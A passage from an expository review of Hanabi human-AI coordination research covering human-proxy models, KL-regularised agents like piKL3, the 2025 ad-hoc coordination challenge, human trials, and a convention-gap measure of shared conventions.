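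The hybrid in the last row is a neural network trained by PPO with high entropy. It also receives a penalty when it gives a low probability to the move that the written policy would make:

training loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × imitation loss.

The written policy steers the network towards a particular set of conventions, which the network then learns to use well over billions of moves of practice. The network averaged 21.97 with the bot, higher than the bot's own self-play score. Its cross-play score was almost as high as that of ordinary PPO.

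Unlike the trained networks, which start with no information about Hanabi, these models have text about the game in their training data. When the researchers tested four models on the H-group conventions, the models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the rules and answered 42% to 75% of the worked examples correctly. This prior exposure probably explains part of their success with the bot even without the guide. It may also help separate runs agree with each other, since they all draw on the same training data.

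## Scoring agents with models of human players

Testing an agent with people takes time and is hard to repeat exactly, so Hanabi researchers often use human proxies, which are models trained on records of human games. A proxy can play thousands of games with every agent under test. An agent's score with a proxy is a good estimate of how well it would play with people only if the proxy responds to an unfamiliar partner much as a person would.

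### Imitating recorded games

The simplest way to build a proxy is behavioural cloning. A network reads one player's history from a recorded game and predicts that player's next move. Training raises the probability it gives to the moves people actually made, by minimising

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln π(a | τ),

where the sum runs over all N recorded moves. Rewards play no part in this, so the network never learns that a third mistake is worse than the first.

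Hu and colleagues tested off-belief learning (OBL) with Clone Bot, a model of human players. They trained it on 240,954 two-player games and 113,900 three-player games from the online board game website Board Game Arena. They also shuffled the colours at random during training, so each game served as an example for every colour. The shuffling raised Clone Bot's self-play score from 19.93 to 21.01 with two players and from 13.07 to 17.46 with three. In tests, Clone Bot always makes the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

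Always choosing the most common action makes a clone more uniform than the people it copies. If 60% of players would discard in some position and 40% would play a card, the clone discards every time. The clone also blends the habits of thousands of people into one player, who may not resemble any of them.

A more serious problem is that a clone learns only from positions that people reached. One unusual mistake can take it to a position for which it has few examples, which makes another mistake more likely. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem using 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a site for Hanabi enthusiasts. People averaged 23.09 points in the two-player games. Two clones trained on those games averaged only about 19 in self-play, and lost all three lives in 11% and 18% of games.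 With three players, people averaged 22.94, but the clones averaged about 5 and 7 and lost all their lives in most games. The records probably contain few examples of such failures, since they include no game with a score of zero.

An unfamiliar agent can cause the same problem by giving the clone hints that people rarely give. The agent may then score badly because the clone responds poorly, even if a person would have coped.

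### Adding practice without losing the human style

Dizdarević and colleagues made their clones more reliable with reinforcement learning. Each proxy starts as a copy of a clone and practises in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the clone's choices:

training loss = (1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proxy's move probabilities are from the clone's. It is zero when the two agree. If the clone gives two moves probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the proxy gives them 10% and 90%, D is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. The weight λ sets how much D counts relative to the score.

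A separate two-player experiment compared agents that started from the same clone but used eight different values of λ. The last column of the table shows how often each agent's first choice matched the human's move in unseen games.

| λ | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Games with all lives lost | Human moves matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 61% |
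| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 66% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 67% |

The clone itself matched 67%. With no penalty, the agent scored higher than the clone in self-play and never lost all its lives, but it did badly when paired with the clone because it had replaced the human conventions with its own. A strong self-play score is therefore no evidence that a proxy still plays like a person, and starting from human data isn't enough to keep it playing like one.

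For the challenge, the researchers set λ to 0.2 and 0.3 for the two-player proxies and to 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player proxies. In self-play, the two-player proxies scored 22.55 and 22.97, and the three-player proxies scored 20.88 and 21.21. None of the four lost all its lives in more than 0.34% of games.

### How much the proxies resemble people

The extra practice made the proxies somewhat less accurate than the clones at predicting human moves. In unseen games with two players, the proxies matched 63% of human moves, compared with 67% for the clones. With three players, the proxies matched 44%, compared with 51% for the clones. Several moves are often reasonable, however, and in the two-player game the human move was among a proxy's top four choices 95% of the time.

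Dizdarević and colleagues also compared the proxies' habits with people's. When a hint token was available, people in the two-player records gave a hint on 47% of turns, and the proxies did so on 45% and 48%. The proxies also had about as much information about the cards they played as people did. These comparisons are weak tests of shared conventions, because two groups can hint equally often but mean different things by the same hint.

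Pairing the proxies with clones is a better test. One three-player clone scored 7.19 with two copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies, so it could evidently still use the proxies' hints. An agent trained from the same clone without the penalty scored only 6.93 with two proxies. The researchers also reviewed one two-player game move by move and judged that the proxies followed the site's conventions on 88% of moves. Many of the errors came from applying the wrong convention, which the researchers considered a humanlike mistake.

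All these checks use human games, the clones or the proxies themselves, so they don't show how a proxy responds to an agent with different conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that a proxy's network takes the whole game so far as input, so its behaviour can change after an unexpected hint. But its training did not reward adapting to such a partner, and the researchers left games pairing the proxies with people to future work.

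Clone Bot has passed one check of this kind. When Hu and colleagues paired it with other-play agents, the teams averaged 14.98 under the scoring system of the 2020 other-play paper, close to the 15.75 that people averaged with other-play in that paper's trial. The games may still have gone differently despite the similar averages, and the check covers only one type of agent. The same pairing scores 8.55 when a team that loses all its lives gets zero, so many of those games probably ended with a third mistake.

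### Scores with Clone Bot

The table gives two-player scores with Clone Bot for each level of OBL and of the k-level hierarchies that Cui and colleagues trained. A third mistake reduces the score to zero.

| Level | OBL | Sequential k-level | Synchronous k-level | Synchronous cognitive hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.80 | 3.03 | 3.70 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 15.61 | 7.64 | 9.95 | 9.26 |
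| 3 | 16.02 | 8.80 | 13.38 | 13.10 |
| 4 | 16.00 | 12.33 | 14.09 | 13.59 |
| 5 | – | 13.03 | 15.86 | 14.59 |

SyKLRBR, the best response to the k-level hierarchy, scored 16.59. Ordinary self-play agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder scored 0.83.

Level 1 of OBL beat other-play by more than five points, although other-play has the higher cross-play score. A difference in conventions may explain this. Other-play agents mostly hint ranks, while Clone Bot hints both colours and ranks, depending on the situation. A level-1 agent assumes no convention behind either kind of hint, so it has less to misunderstand. Level 2 adds almost two points, and further levels add little.

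Cui and colleagues describe SyKLRBR's 16.59 as the best result with a human proxy. They compare it with a score of 16.00 for OBL level 4, which appears in one copy of the off-belief paper, but another copy gives 16.76, which would put OBL level 4 ahead. A change to Clone Bot may explain the two scores. Hu and colleagues describe a bot trained on 240,954 two-player games and Cui and colleagues one trained on 208,974, yet both papers list identical scores for other-play and sequential k-level training. Neither paper explains the mismatch. With either OBL figure, the two methods are within 0.6 points of each other and at least four points below Clone Bot's score with a copy of itself.

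In the three-player game, extra levels did not help beyond level 2, although cross-play scores kept rising. Hu and colleagues averaged the scores of teams with one Clone Bot and teams with two:

| Agent | With Clone Bot |
| --- | --- |
| Other-play | 12.18 |
| OBL level 1 | 13.10 |
| OBL level 2 | 14.09 |
| OBL level 3 | 13.96 |
| OBL level 4 | 13.88 |

Each OBL score with Clone Bot has a standard error of more than 0.4, so levels 2 to 4 are effectively tied. The three-player Clone Bot is also a weak player, which limits how well any team that includes it can score.

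### The 2025 challenge

Because researchers don't usually share their proxies or the human games behind them, groups can't easily check each other's results. Dizdarević and colleagues set up a public challenge to fix this. They keep their proxies on a server, so nobody can train against them. Entrants register in advance and get one evaluation of 1,000 games for each number of players. They may train on a public set of 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. In an optional second task, entrants predict human moves in games that the organisers keep private.

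The first leaderboard, from 2025, had these average scores:

| Method | Two players | Three players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OBL level 4 | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a clone, public games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by reinforcement learning, public games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play (PPO) | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
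| DeepSeek-R1 without them | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone, public games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| For reference: best response to a clone, all games | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| For reference: the proxies among themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with many self-play agents, including saved versions from earlier in their training. Here the population had 36 agents, with four versions of each.

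OBL came first in the two-player setting without using any human data. It has no three-player score because the organisers had no trained three-player agents to test.

The best response to a clone scored within two points of OBL even though the clone was trained on so few games. When the clone was trained on the full collection, the same method scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies score with each other. The small dataset was therefore the main obstacle for this method in the two-player game.

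Predicting people's moves is a different skill from playing well with them. The clone trained on public games predicted human moves better than any other challenge entry that attempted the second task, but scored only 2.12 with the proxies. OBL predicted human moves less well but scored ten times as much.

Other-play's median score was 19, five points above its mean, which suggests that many games ended in zero and pulled the mean down. The gap between other-play and OBL also reflects a difference in networks, not only in methods. The organisers trained other-play with a network that had no memory of earlier turns, while the released OBL agents have a memory.

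DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, chose each move from a written description of the game. Its team lost all three lives in at least half of its two-player games. It did better with three players, where it had the highest score of any entry, but this is weak evidence because it played only 100 games instead of 1,000. The three-player prompt printed in the paper also swaps two numbers in the rules, giving the team three hint tokens and eight lives.

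### Newer agents

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reports scores from November 2026 for play with an "AH2AC2 bot", named after the challenge's initials. The bot scores 23.80 with a copy of itself, more than either of the challenge's two-player proxies, so it may be a different version. Scores with this bot are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. As before, the language models wrote their policies as programs, some of them with a guide to the H-group conventions.

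| Agent | Cross-play | With the AH2AC2 bot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OBL level 4, original version | 23.76 | 19.70 |
| OBL level 6, new version | 24.32 | 14.92 |
| PPO, ordinary entropy bonus | 15.63 | 13.60 |
| PPO, high entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 |
| GPT-5.5, no guide | 12.97 | 13.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no guide | 15.60 | 11.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with guide | 10.49 | 13.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no guide | 13.19 | 4.88 |

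The high-entropy agents have the best cross-play score in the table, but they did no better with the bot than ordinary self-play agents did. Strong regularisation made their conventions consistent from run to run without making them more like the bot's. The newer OBL agents also beat the original ones in cross-play but did almost five points worse with the bot. The two versions differ in both the number of levels and the learning algorithm, so the table doesn't show which change was responsible.

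The scores for programs written by language models varied widely between runs. Claude Sonnet 5's average without the guide has a standard error of 3.23, too large to tell whether the guide helped it with this bot. These three models also wrote programs that scored lower in self-play than those by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in the same study.

### Whose play the proxies copy

All the hanab.live games follow the H-group conventions, which players study and practise, and which someone who has just learned Hanabi doesn't know. Under these conventions, a player's "chop" is the oldest card in her hand that no hint has marked, and it is normally the next card she discards. A hint that marks the chop may mean "keep this card", while one that doesn't generally means "play". If a hint marks several cards, further rules decide which one it is about.

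Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the conventions are a collection of techniques that players combine differently depending on their skill. The records therefore contain varied styles, but all the players learned from the same guide. Their average score of 23.09 also suggests that they were practised. Board Game Arena draws a wider range of players, so Clone Bot is probably the better model of a casual player, though it is less reliable than the newer proxies.

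OBL's original level-4 agents average 21.04 points with the challenge's proxies and about 16 or 17 with Clone Bot. The challenge's proxies score only about two points higher than Clone Bot in self-play, so their greater strength alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Similar conventions may help. The version of the H-group rules that the organisers gave DeepSeek-R1 recommends colour hints over rank hints in most cases, and higher levels of OBL also use a colour hint to mark a playable card. But the same OBL agents score only 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, which also follows the H-group rules, so similar conventions alone don't ensure a high score. The learned proxies may tolerate departures from the conventions better than a program with fixed rules does, and no one has measured whether club players are as tolerant.

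A proxy's network also stays the same between games, while people can discuss a misunderstanding afterward or remember an odd hint when they see it again. Only trials with real people can measure how much this learning helps.

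## Building on human data and playing with real people

A model of human players can be a starting point for training as well as a test partner. Off-belief learning (OBL) and k-level training usually start from random play. An agent that starts from a human model instead can read a hint the way people usually mean it, even when nobody could work out the convention from the rules.

### A choice rule that stays close to human play

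An agent that copies the human model also copies people's mistakes, while one that only maximises its score may make moves that people can't interpret. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a compromise called piKL:

P(a | τ) ∝ π_human(a | τ) × exp(Q(a | τ) / λ)

Here π_human is the human model's probability for an action, and Q is a search program's estimate of the further points after that action. A larger λ keeps the agent closer to the human model and gives less weight to the expected points. If the human model gave every action the same probability, the rule would be OBL's softmax rule with λ as the temperature. The rule maximizes expected points minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human model.

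Suppose a Hanabi player is deciding whether to discard, give a hint or gamble on playing a card. The table uses invented probabilities and values:

| Action | Human model | Expected points | Choice at λ = 10 | Choice at λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discard | 60% | 17 | 57% | 28% |
| Hint | 30% | 18 | 31% | 38% |
| Play | 10% | 19 | 12% | 34% |

Only differences in expected points matter, so we can subtract 17 from each value. At λ = 1, the weights are 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.60, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each by their total of 2.15 gives the last column.

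In cooperative games, always taking the action with the highest probability works better in practice. This player would then discard at λ = 10 and hint at λ = 1, and would play the card only if λ were below about 0.9. The rule never selects an action that the human model gives zero probability, however many points that action is expected to earn.

### From game records to a partner

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this rule three times to build a two-player Hanabi agent called piKL3. The team began with a behavioural clone trained on about 240,000 games from Board Game Arena. They kept every game from the period they sampled, including bad ones, and the average score was only 15.88. The clone scored 19.72 with a copy of itself and predicted 64% of human moves.

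The first step was to build a better human model. The clone plays like an average user, so an agent trained with it gets little practice with strong partners. Hu and colleagues therefore had the clone play 250,000 new games using search. On each turn, the program sampled hands the player might hold, tried every legal move in simulated games and chose a move by the piKL rule, with the clone as the human model. Each player in each game got a different λ, mostly between 1 and 10, so the games ranged from ordinary human play to very strong play that still looked fairly human. A new network was then trained to imitate these games, with the approximate λ as an extra input. In self-play, it scored 21.81 with λ set to 10 and 22.66 with λ set to 1.

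This step was expensive. One game took about five minutes on a GPU, and the full set kept 500 GPUs busy for 42 hours.

Next, Hu and colleagues trained a best response to the improved model. An ordinary best response may discover odd moves that happen to make its simulated partner play slightly better but would only confuse a person. To discourage this, they changed the Q-learning target so that the agent's next action is the one that maximises

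Q(a | τ) + λ ln π_clone(a | τ), with λ = 0.1.

With this λ, a move the clone makes 1% of the time has to be worth about 0.39 points more than one it makes half the time. The penalty mainly decides between moves of nearly equal value. The resulting agent scored between 22.99 and 23.34 with the improved human model, depending on the skill level the model was set to imitate.

The last step takes place during play. People do things that were not in either network's training, and the best response may then make a serious mistake. The agent therefore runs a search before each move that stays close to the best response policy. Hu and colleagues set λ to 2, so the search departs from the best response only when it predicts that the best response's move would lead to a large loss.

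Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with BR-BC, an unregularised best response to the original clone. BR-BC comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), which used the cooking game Overcooked. With the Hanabi clone, BR-BC averaged 23.19 points. Hu and colleagues suspected overfitting because the score was so high with such a weak partner.

### The same steps as levels of reasoning

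Hu and colleagues don't present piKL3 as a k-level hierarchy, but its steps closely resemble one that starts with people:

| Level | K-level training | piKL3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Random player | Clone of human players |
| 1 | Best response to level 0 | Clone with search, which assumes that its partner is the clone |
| 2 | Best response to level 1 | Best response to the improved human model |

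BR-BC stops at level 1. The search during play doesn't add a level 3, because it still assumes the partner follows a version of the improved human model.

Starting with a clone of human players gives even a level-1 agent a reason to give useful hints, because the clone, unlike a random partner, acts on them. Regularisation also helps with the ties that can grow into private signals in an ordinary k-level hierarchy. When two hints are equally good, a piKL3 agent picks the one that people use more often. Every training step also stays close to the same clone, while an ordinary level-2 agent is tied only to level 1.

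OBL could also start from a human model, because its base policy π0 can be chosen freely. Meta AI describes random play as only one option. If π0 were a clone of human play, an agent would interpret each past hint as if a person had given it. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Cui and colleagues came closest when they let OBL agents practise with recordings of a human proxy, but their agents still interpreted hints as coming from the OBL level below.

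The combination might not work better with people than a best response to a human model does. OBL would assume that its partner will follow the new policy π1 from now on, while a person would probably keep playing like a person. A best response assumes human moves in both the past and the future.

### Playing with strangers

In the first of two trials, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, the Board Game Arena forum, social media advertisements and two Discord channels for Hanabi enthusiasts. Each tester played one game with piKL3, one with BR-BC and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order was random, and all players had random usernames. The two agents also waited longer before difficult moves, so that their speed wouldn't give them away. The players couldn't chat, and a team that lost all three lives scored zero.

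| Testers, by their own description | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |

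The figures after ± are standard errors. The results only weakly support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that both agents did better than the human experts. PiKL3's lead of 2.64 points is only about 1.4 times the combined standard error, if we treat the two averages as independent. A paired comparison could be more precise, since the same testers produced both averages, but the paper doesn't report one. The difference between the two agents is much too small to interpret.

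The overall result also depends on which testers took part. Experts did best with other experts, probably because they knew the same few sets of conventions. Based on the averages in the table, human experts would have been better partners than piKL3 if more than about 56% of the testers had been experts.

BR-BC's score fell from 23.19 with the clone it trained with to 16.73 with people. Some of the drop must come from the weaker testers, but even the 14 experts averaged only 16.93 with it. A high score with a human model can therefore greatly overstate how well an agent will do with people.

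### Playing with the same experts repeatedly

The second trial tested whether piKL3 suited strong players better than BR-BC did. Experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They earned $0.60 per point, or about $2,900 in total for all the games.

| | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
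| Perfect games | 22.5% ± 4.0% | 31.9% ± 4.4% |

Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for perfect games, and call both results "strongly suggestive". These values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.12. The standard errors may also be too small, because each expert played many games and those games aren't independent.

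BR-BC scored 4.3 points higher here than in the experts' single games with it, and piKL3 scored 2.9 points higher. The experts may have learned each agent's habits, but the two trials may also have involved different people.

Neither trial shows which part of piKL3 helps. Hu and colleagues couldn't run enough games to test the three steps separately. They also left out OBL and k-level agents because those agents score only about 16 with a similar clone, while piKL3 and BR-BC score about 23. They considered the comparison unfair because OBL and k-level training use no human data.

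### When players prefer the agent that scores no better

The best-documented trial of an agent trained without human data tested other-play rather than OBL. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) paired 29 people with an other-play agent and with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. After a practice game, each person played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The six games and the questionnaires took each person 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

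The agents' scores did not differ measurably (p = 0.71), but the players clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and more reliable, and thought it was the better Hanabi player. Mental workload was the only comparison without a clear winner. Some players found other-play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. After it ignored several hints, one complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

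Three players reached 24 points with other-play, yet all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of them had scored 57 points over three games with other-play and 28 with SmartBot. The 19 people who rated their own experience above 5 out of 7 rated other-play lower than the other ten did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts depend on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner.

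Scores were higher in the second set of three games than in the first (p = 0.009), although every player had switched agents in between. Siu and colleagues attribute this to people adapting their play. They also note that human players commonly agree on conventions before a game and review it afterwards, so they rarely train to play with a stranger without prior agreement, as other-play assumes.

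Other trials have compared different kinds of agent:

- The 2020 other-play paper reported an average of 15.8 points with people for other-play and 9.2 for a self-play agent. It was a small trial in which each person played one game with each agent, using only two shuffles of the deck, and teams kept their points after losing all three lives.
- Two groups built rule-based agents on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful. Siu and colleagues put their average score with people at about 15, over hundreds of participants. In one of these trials, which Fukushima and colleagues describe, 41% of players took such an agent for a human, compared with 24% for a simpler program.
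- In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two games each with another person, with a rule-based agent called Piers and with a learned agent called Rainbow, which had trained with the rule-based one. The researchers used the games to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems.

### An ambiguous trial of off-belief learning

An OBL agent may have been among the seven Hanabi agents in a contest held by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, in which 21 people played two games with each agent. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winner, Cyclone, which averaged 16.5 points, four more than an agent labelled 'SAD "off-belief"'.

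The label cites the OBL paper, but Kantack doesn't give the agent's level. He also calls the agent the previous champion at playing with people, but the trial he cites for this, by Siu and colleagues, tested other-play, so the label may be a mistake. The number of games is also unclear. Two games with each of 21 people would make 42 per agent, but Kantack reports at least 49 for each agent shown, and Johns Hopkins APL gives 40 in its article about the contest.

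Cyclone is good evidence that even a small amount of human data can help. It scores each possible move on 12 features, such as whether the move plays a card that a hint has singled out. Kantack first set the weights of these features to match 376 of his own decisions, and the resulting clone agreed with him 64% of the time. He then adjusted the weights to produce an agent that scored well in games with the clone. This final agent was less likely than a self-play version to play a singled-out card, because the clone, like Kantack, sometimes singled out cards that weren't playable. It also discarded more often, apparently so that its partner wouldn't have to.

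The other direct evidence on how OBL plays with people is a sentence from Meta AI, which released a public demo in 2022. Meta AI reported that many Hanabi players found OBL agents more intuitive than earlier ones, but gave no scores, number of players or details of the comparison. No published trial seems to have paired k-level agents with people. The claim that either method works well with people therefore depends almost entirely on tests with human proxies, and BR-BC's results show how misleading scores with a human model can be.

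### When human data is worth using

The main argument for human data is that a community may teach conventions, such as the H-group's, that nobody could work out from the rules alone. Reasoning from random play may produce similar conventions, such as using a colour hint to mark a playable card, but there is no reason to expect it to reproduce the whole system. An agent trained on the community's games can learn that system directly.

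That agent may be a poor partner for anyone else. Hu and colleagues found that their agents did less well with experts than other experts did, and suggest that this is partly because Board Game Arena has few expert players. Game records can also misrepresent how people play. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, so a collection of finished games may contain too few examples of people recovering from mistakes.

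Human data is also hard to collect and use. Hu and colleagues call the need for large amounts of it the main limitation of piKL3, and most tasks have no archive of 240,000 games. Clones trained on small collections can fail in basic ways. The 2019 Overcooked experiments used about 16 games per kitchen layout, and some of the clones got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other. The 2025 challenge's results with human proxies also suggest that the choice between OBL and a best response to a clone depends heavily on how much data is available, since the best response beat OBL only when the clone had learned from the full collection of games.

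Training without human data also makes it easier to study why coordination works. Researchers can trace a convention through the levels of OBL and see which behavior at one level made an inference possible at the next. If a clone of human play uses the same convention, they may not be able to tell whether people worked it out from the game or learned it from a guide.

Written instructions may offer some of the benefits of human data without requiring records of human games. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) used a language model to estimate which moves fit an instruction, then steered an agent's training towards those moves. In Hanabi, people coordinated much better with the agents when they knew the agents' instructions. This approach lets people and agents agree on a convention before the game, as human players often do, although zero-shot coordination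 doesn't allow it.

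## Measuring which conventions agents and people use

A game's score reflects how well two players cooperate, but it doesn't identify the conventions they share. To find those, researchers can look at individual moves and check how often players take a risk that the hints alone wouldn't justify and still succeed. In September 2026, Fukushima and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called the convention gap:

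convention gap = average predicted failure rate − observed failure rate.

The prediction for each play is the chance that the card will fail, given only the hints and the cards in view.

### The literal risk of a play

Suppose hints have told Bob that one of his cards is red or blue and that it isn't a 1. The red stack has reached 1, and the blue stack has reached 3, so it includes a blue 2 and a blue 3. Bob can see a red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and another blue 3 in Alice's hand and the discard pile.

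| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies left | Playable now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight remaining copies are playable, so the predicted failure rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made 100 plays with this predicted failure rate and ten failed, the convention gap would be 62.5 − 10 = 52.5 percentage points.

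In this example, Bob has no information about his other cards. If he had some, the calculation would have to cover his whole hand, because a hint about one card can rule out possibilities for another. In the human games that Fukushima and colleagues studied, treating each card separately would have raised the gap from 26.2 to 28.2 points.

The prediction leaves out why Alice chose her hints. The gap cannot exceed the average predicted failure rate, and a card that the hints fully identify adds nothing to the gap.

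### When the gap must be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero as the number of games grows if three conditions hold:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their visible results, such as which cards a hint marks.
- The player acts only on what she has seen in the game.

Under the second condition, the partner's choices cancel out of Bayes' rule, so card counting gives the right probabilities. A random base policy cancels out in the same way in off-belief learning.

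A partner who names the colour or rank of a randomly chosen card meets this condition. One who picks at random among the legal hints does not quite meet it, and in simulations such partners produced gaps of 0.10 to 0.53 points. With partners that met the condition exactly, the gap was −0.01 points over about two million plays.

If the gap differs from zero by more than sampling error, at least one condition must therefore have failed. If the shuffle was fair and the player had no outside information, the partner's choices must have revealed more than their literal content. Records of online games can't fully rule out outside information, such as chat or a telling pause before a move.

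Even a reliably positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention. A partner may point out playable cards just because that is useful, without expecting the player to infer anything. A player who always plays the hinted card will then succeed more often than chance predicts. Simulated pairs of this kind had gaps of up to 15.5 points.

The gap also depends on both players. In a 2017 experiment by Eger and colleagues, people played with several programs. With each program, the cards people played had a predicted failure rate of about 40%. The gap was 24.1 points with a program called Full, which chooses hints to get the person to take particular actions, and 6.2 points with Outer, which doesn't. People who had played with both programs showed the same pattern.

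A gap of zero can be misleading too. An agent that plays only cards it is sure of always has a gap of zero, whatever its partner's hints mean. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. When a level-1 off-belief learning (OBL) agent played with a level-5 agent, its overall gap was only 0.1 points, but the gap was −19.5 for cards that no hint had marked and 2.5 for cards marked once.

### Agents and people on the same scale

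The table compares people on hanab.live with the five released levels of OBL, each playing with a copy of itself. The human data cover 9,017 plays from 425 two-player games.

| Players | Predicted failure rate | Observed failure rate | Convention gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OBL level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| OBL level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| OBL level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
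| OBL level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| OBL level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

Higher levels of OBL play cards that look riskier from the hints alone, yet they fail less often than level 1. People play cards that look even riskier, and the gap between how risky their plays look and how often they fail is larger. Stronger overall play doesn't explain this larger gap, since people averaged 18.52 points per game and level 5 averaged 24.16.

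In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, broke these gaps down by situation:

| Card played | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap | People: share of plays | People: gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right after a colour hint marked it | 40.4% | 40.3 | 29.0% | 40.9 |
| Right after a rank hint marked it | 24.3% | 11.9 | 24.5% | 20.1 |
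| Marked by an earlier hint | 33.7% | 6.4 | 41.1% | 16.8 |
| Never marked, newest card | 0.8% | 23.5 | 2.9% | 48.8 |
| Never marked, older card | 0.7% | 18.3 | 2.5% | 43.2 |

At level 5, 41.1% of plays made right after a colour hint are predicted to fail, but only 0.8% do. These plays make up 40.4% of all plays, so they contribute 0.404 × 40.3 = 16.3 points to the overall gap between predicted and observed failures, or three quarters of it. People have almost the same gap on plays made right after a colour hint, but these are a smaller share of their plays.

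The convention doesn't depend on playing the card at once. Level 5's largest gaps, about 62 points, were for cards it knew only by colour and had held for at least one more turn. The original hint may have marked these cards as playable, or the lack of a later warning from the partner may have helped. The gap doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Fukushima and Puphal also compared people with each OBL level across 21 more specific situations. In 11 of them, people's gap was larger than any OBL level's. In the other ten, the average difference between people and the agents fell from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2. Level 5 was 2.4 points closer to people than level 2 was, but this difference isn't statistically significant (95% interval −0.6 to 3.5).

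This comparison leaves out the situations where people differ most clearly from the agents. It therefore suggests only that level 2 already has most of the conventions that people and OBL share, not that people play like level 2.

The human results held up in a second collection of 1,858 hanab.live games that the organisers of the 2025 human-proxy challenge released. The gap in this collection was 27.62 points, and its pattern across situations had a correlation of 0.97 with the pattern in the first collection.

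People also start using conventions earlier in the game than level 5 does. During the first five turns, their gap was 18.3 points and level 5's was 6.8. By the middle of the game, the gaps were similar, at 39.2 and 36.7.

### A hint about one card that means "play another"

The clearest difference between people and OBL involves a move called a finesse. *Level 2*, a page from an online guide to Hanabi conventions, gives a two-player example. The blue stack has reached 1. Bob knows that one of his cards is blue, and no hint has marked any other card that could be a blue 2. Alice gives him a hint about 3s, which tells him his blue card is the blue 3.

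Bob can't play the blue 3 yet because the blue 2 hasn't been played, so the hint, taken literally, gives him nothing to do now. But under the convention, Alice is promising that he also holds the blue 2, and that it is his newest unmarked card. He plays that card without any direct information about it, and then he can play the blue 3.

If another marked card could be the blue 2, Bob would play that one instead, which is called a prompt. The guide also allows a bluff, in which the newest card turns out to be a different playable card, such as a red 1.

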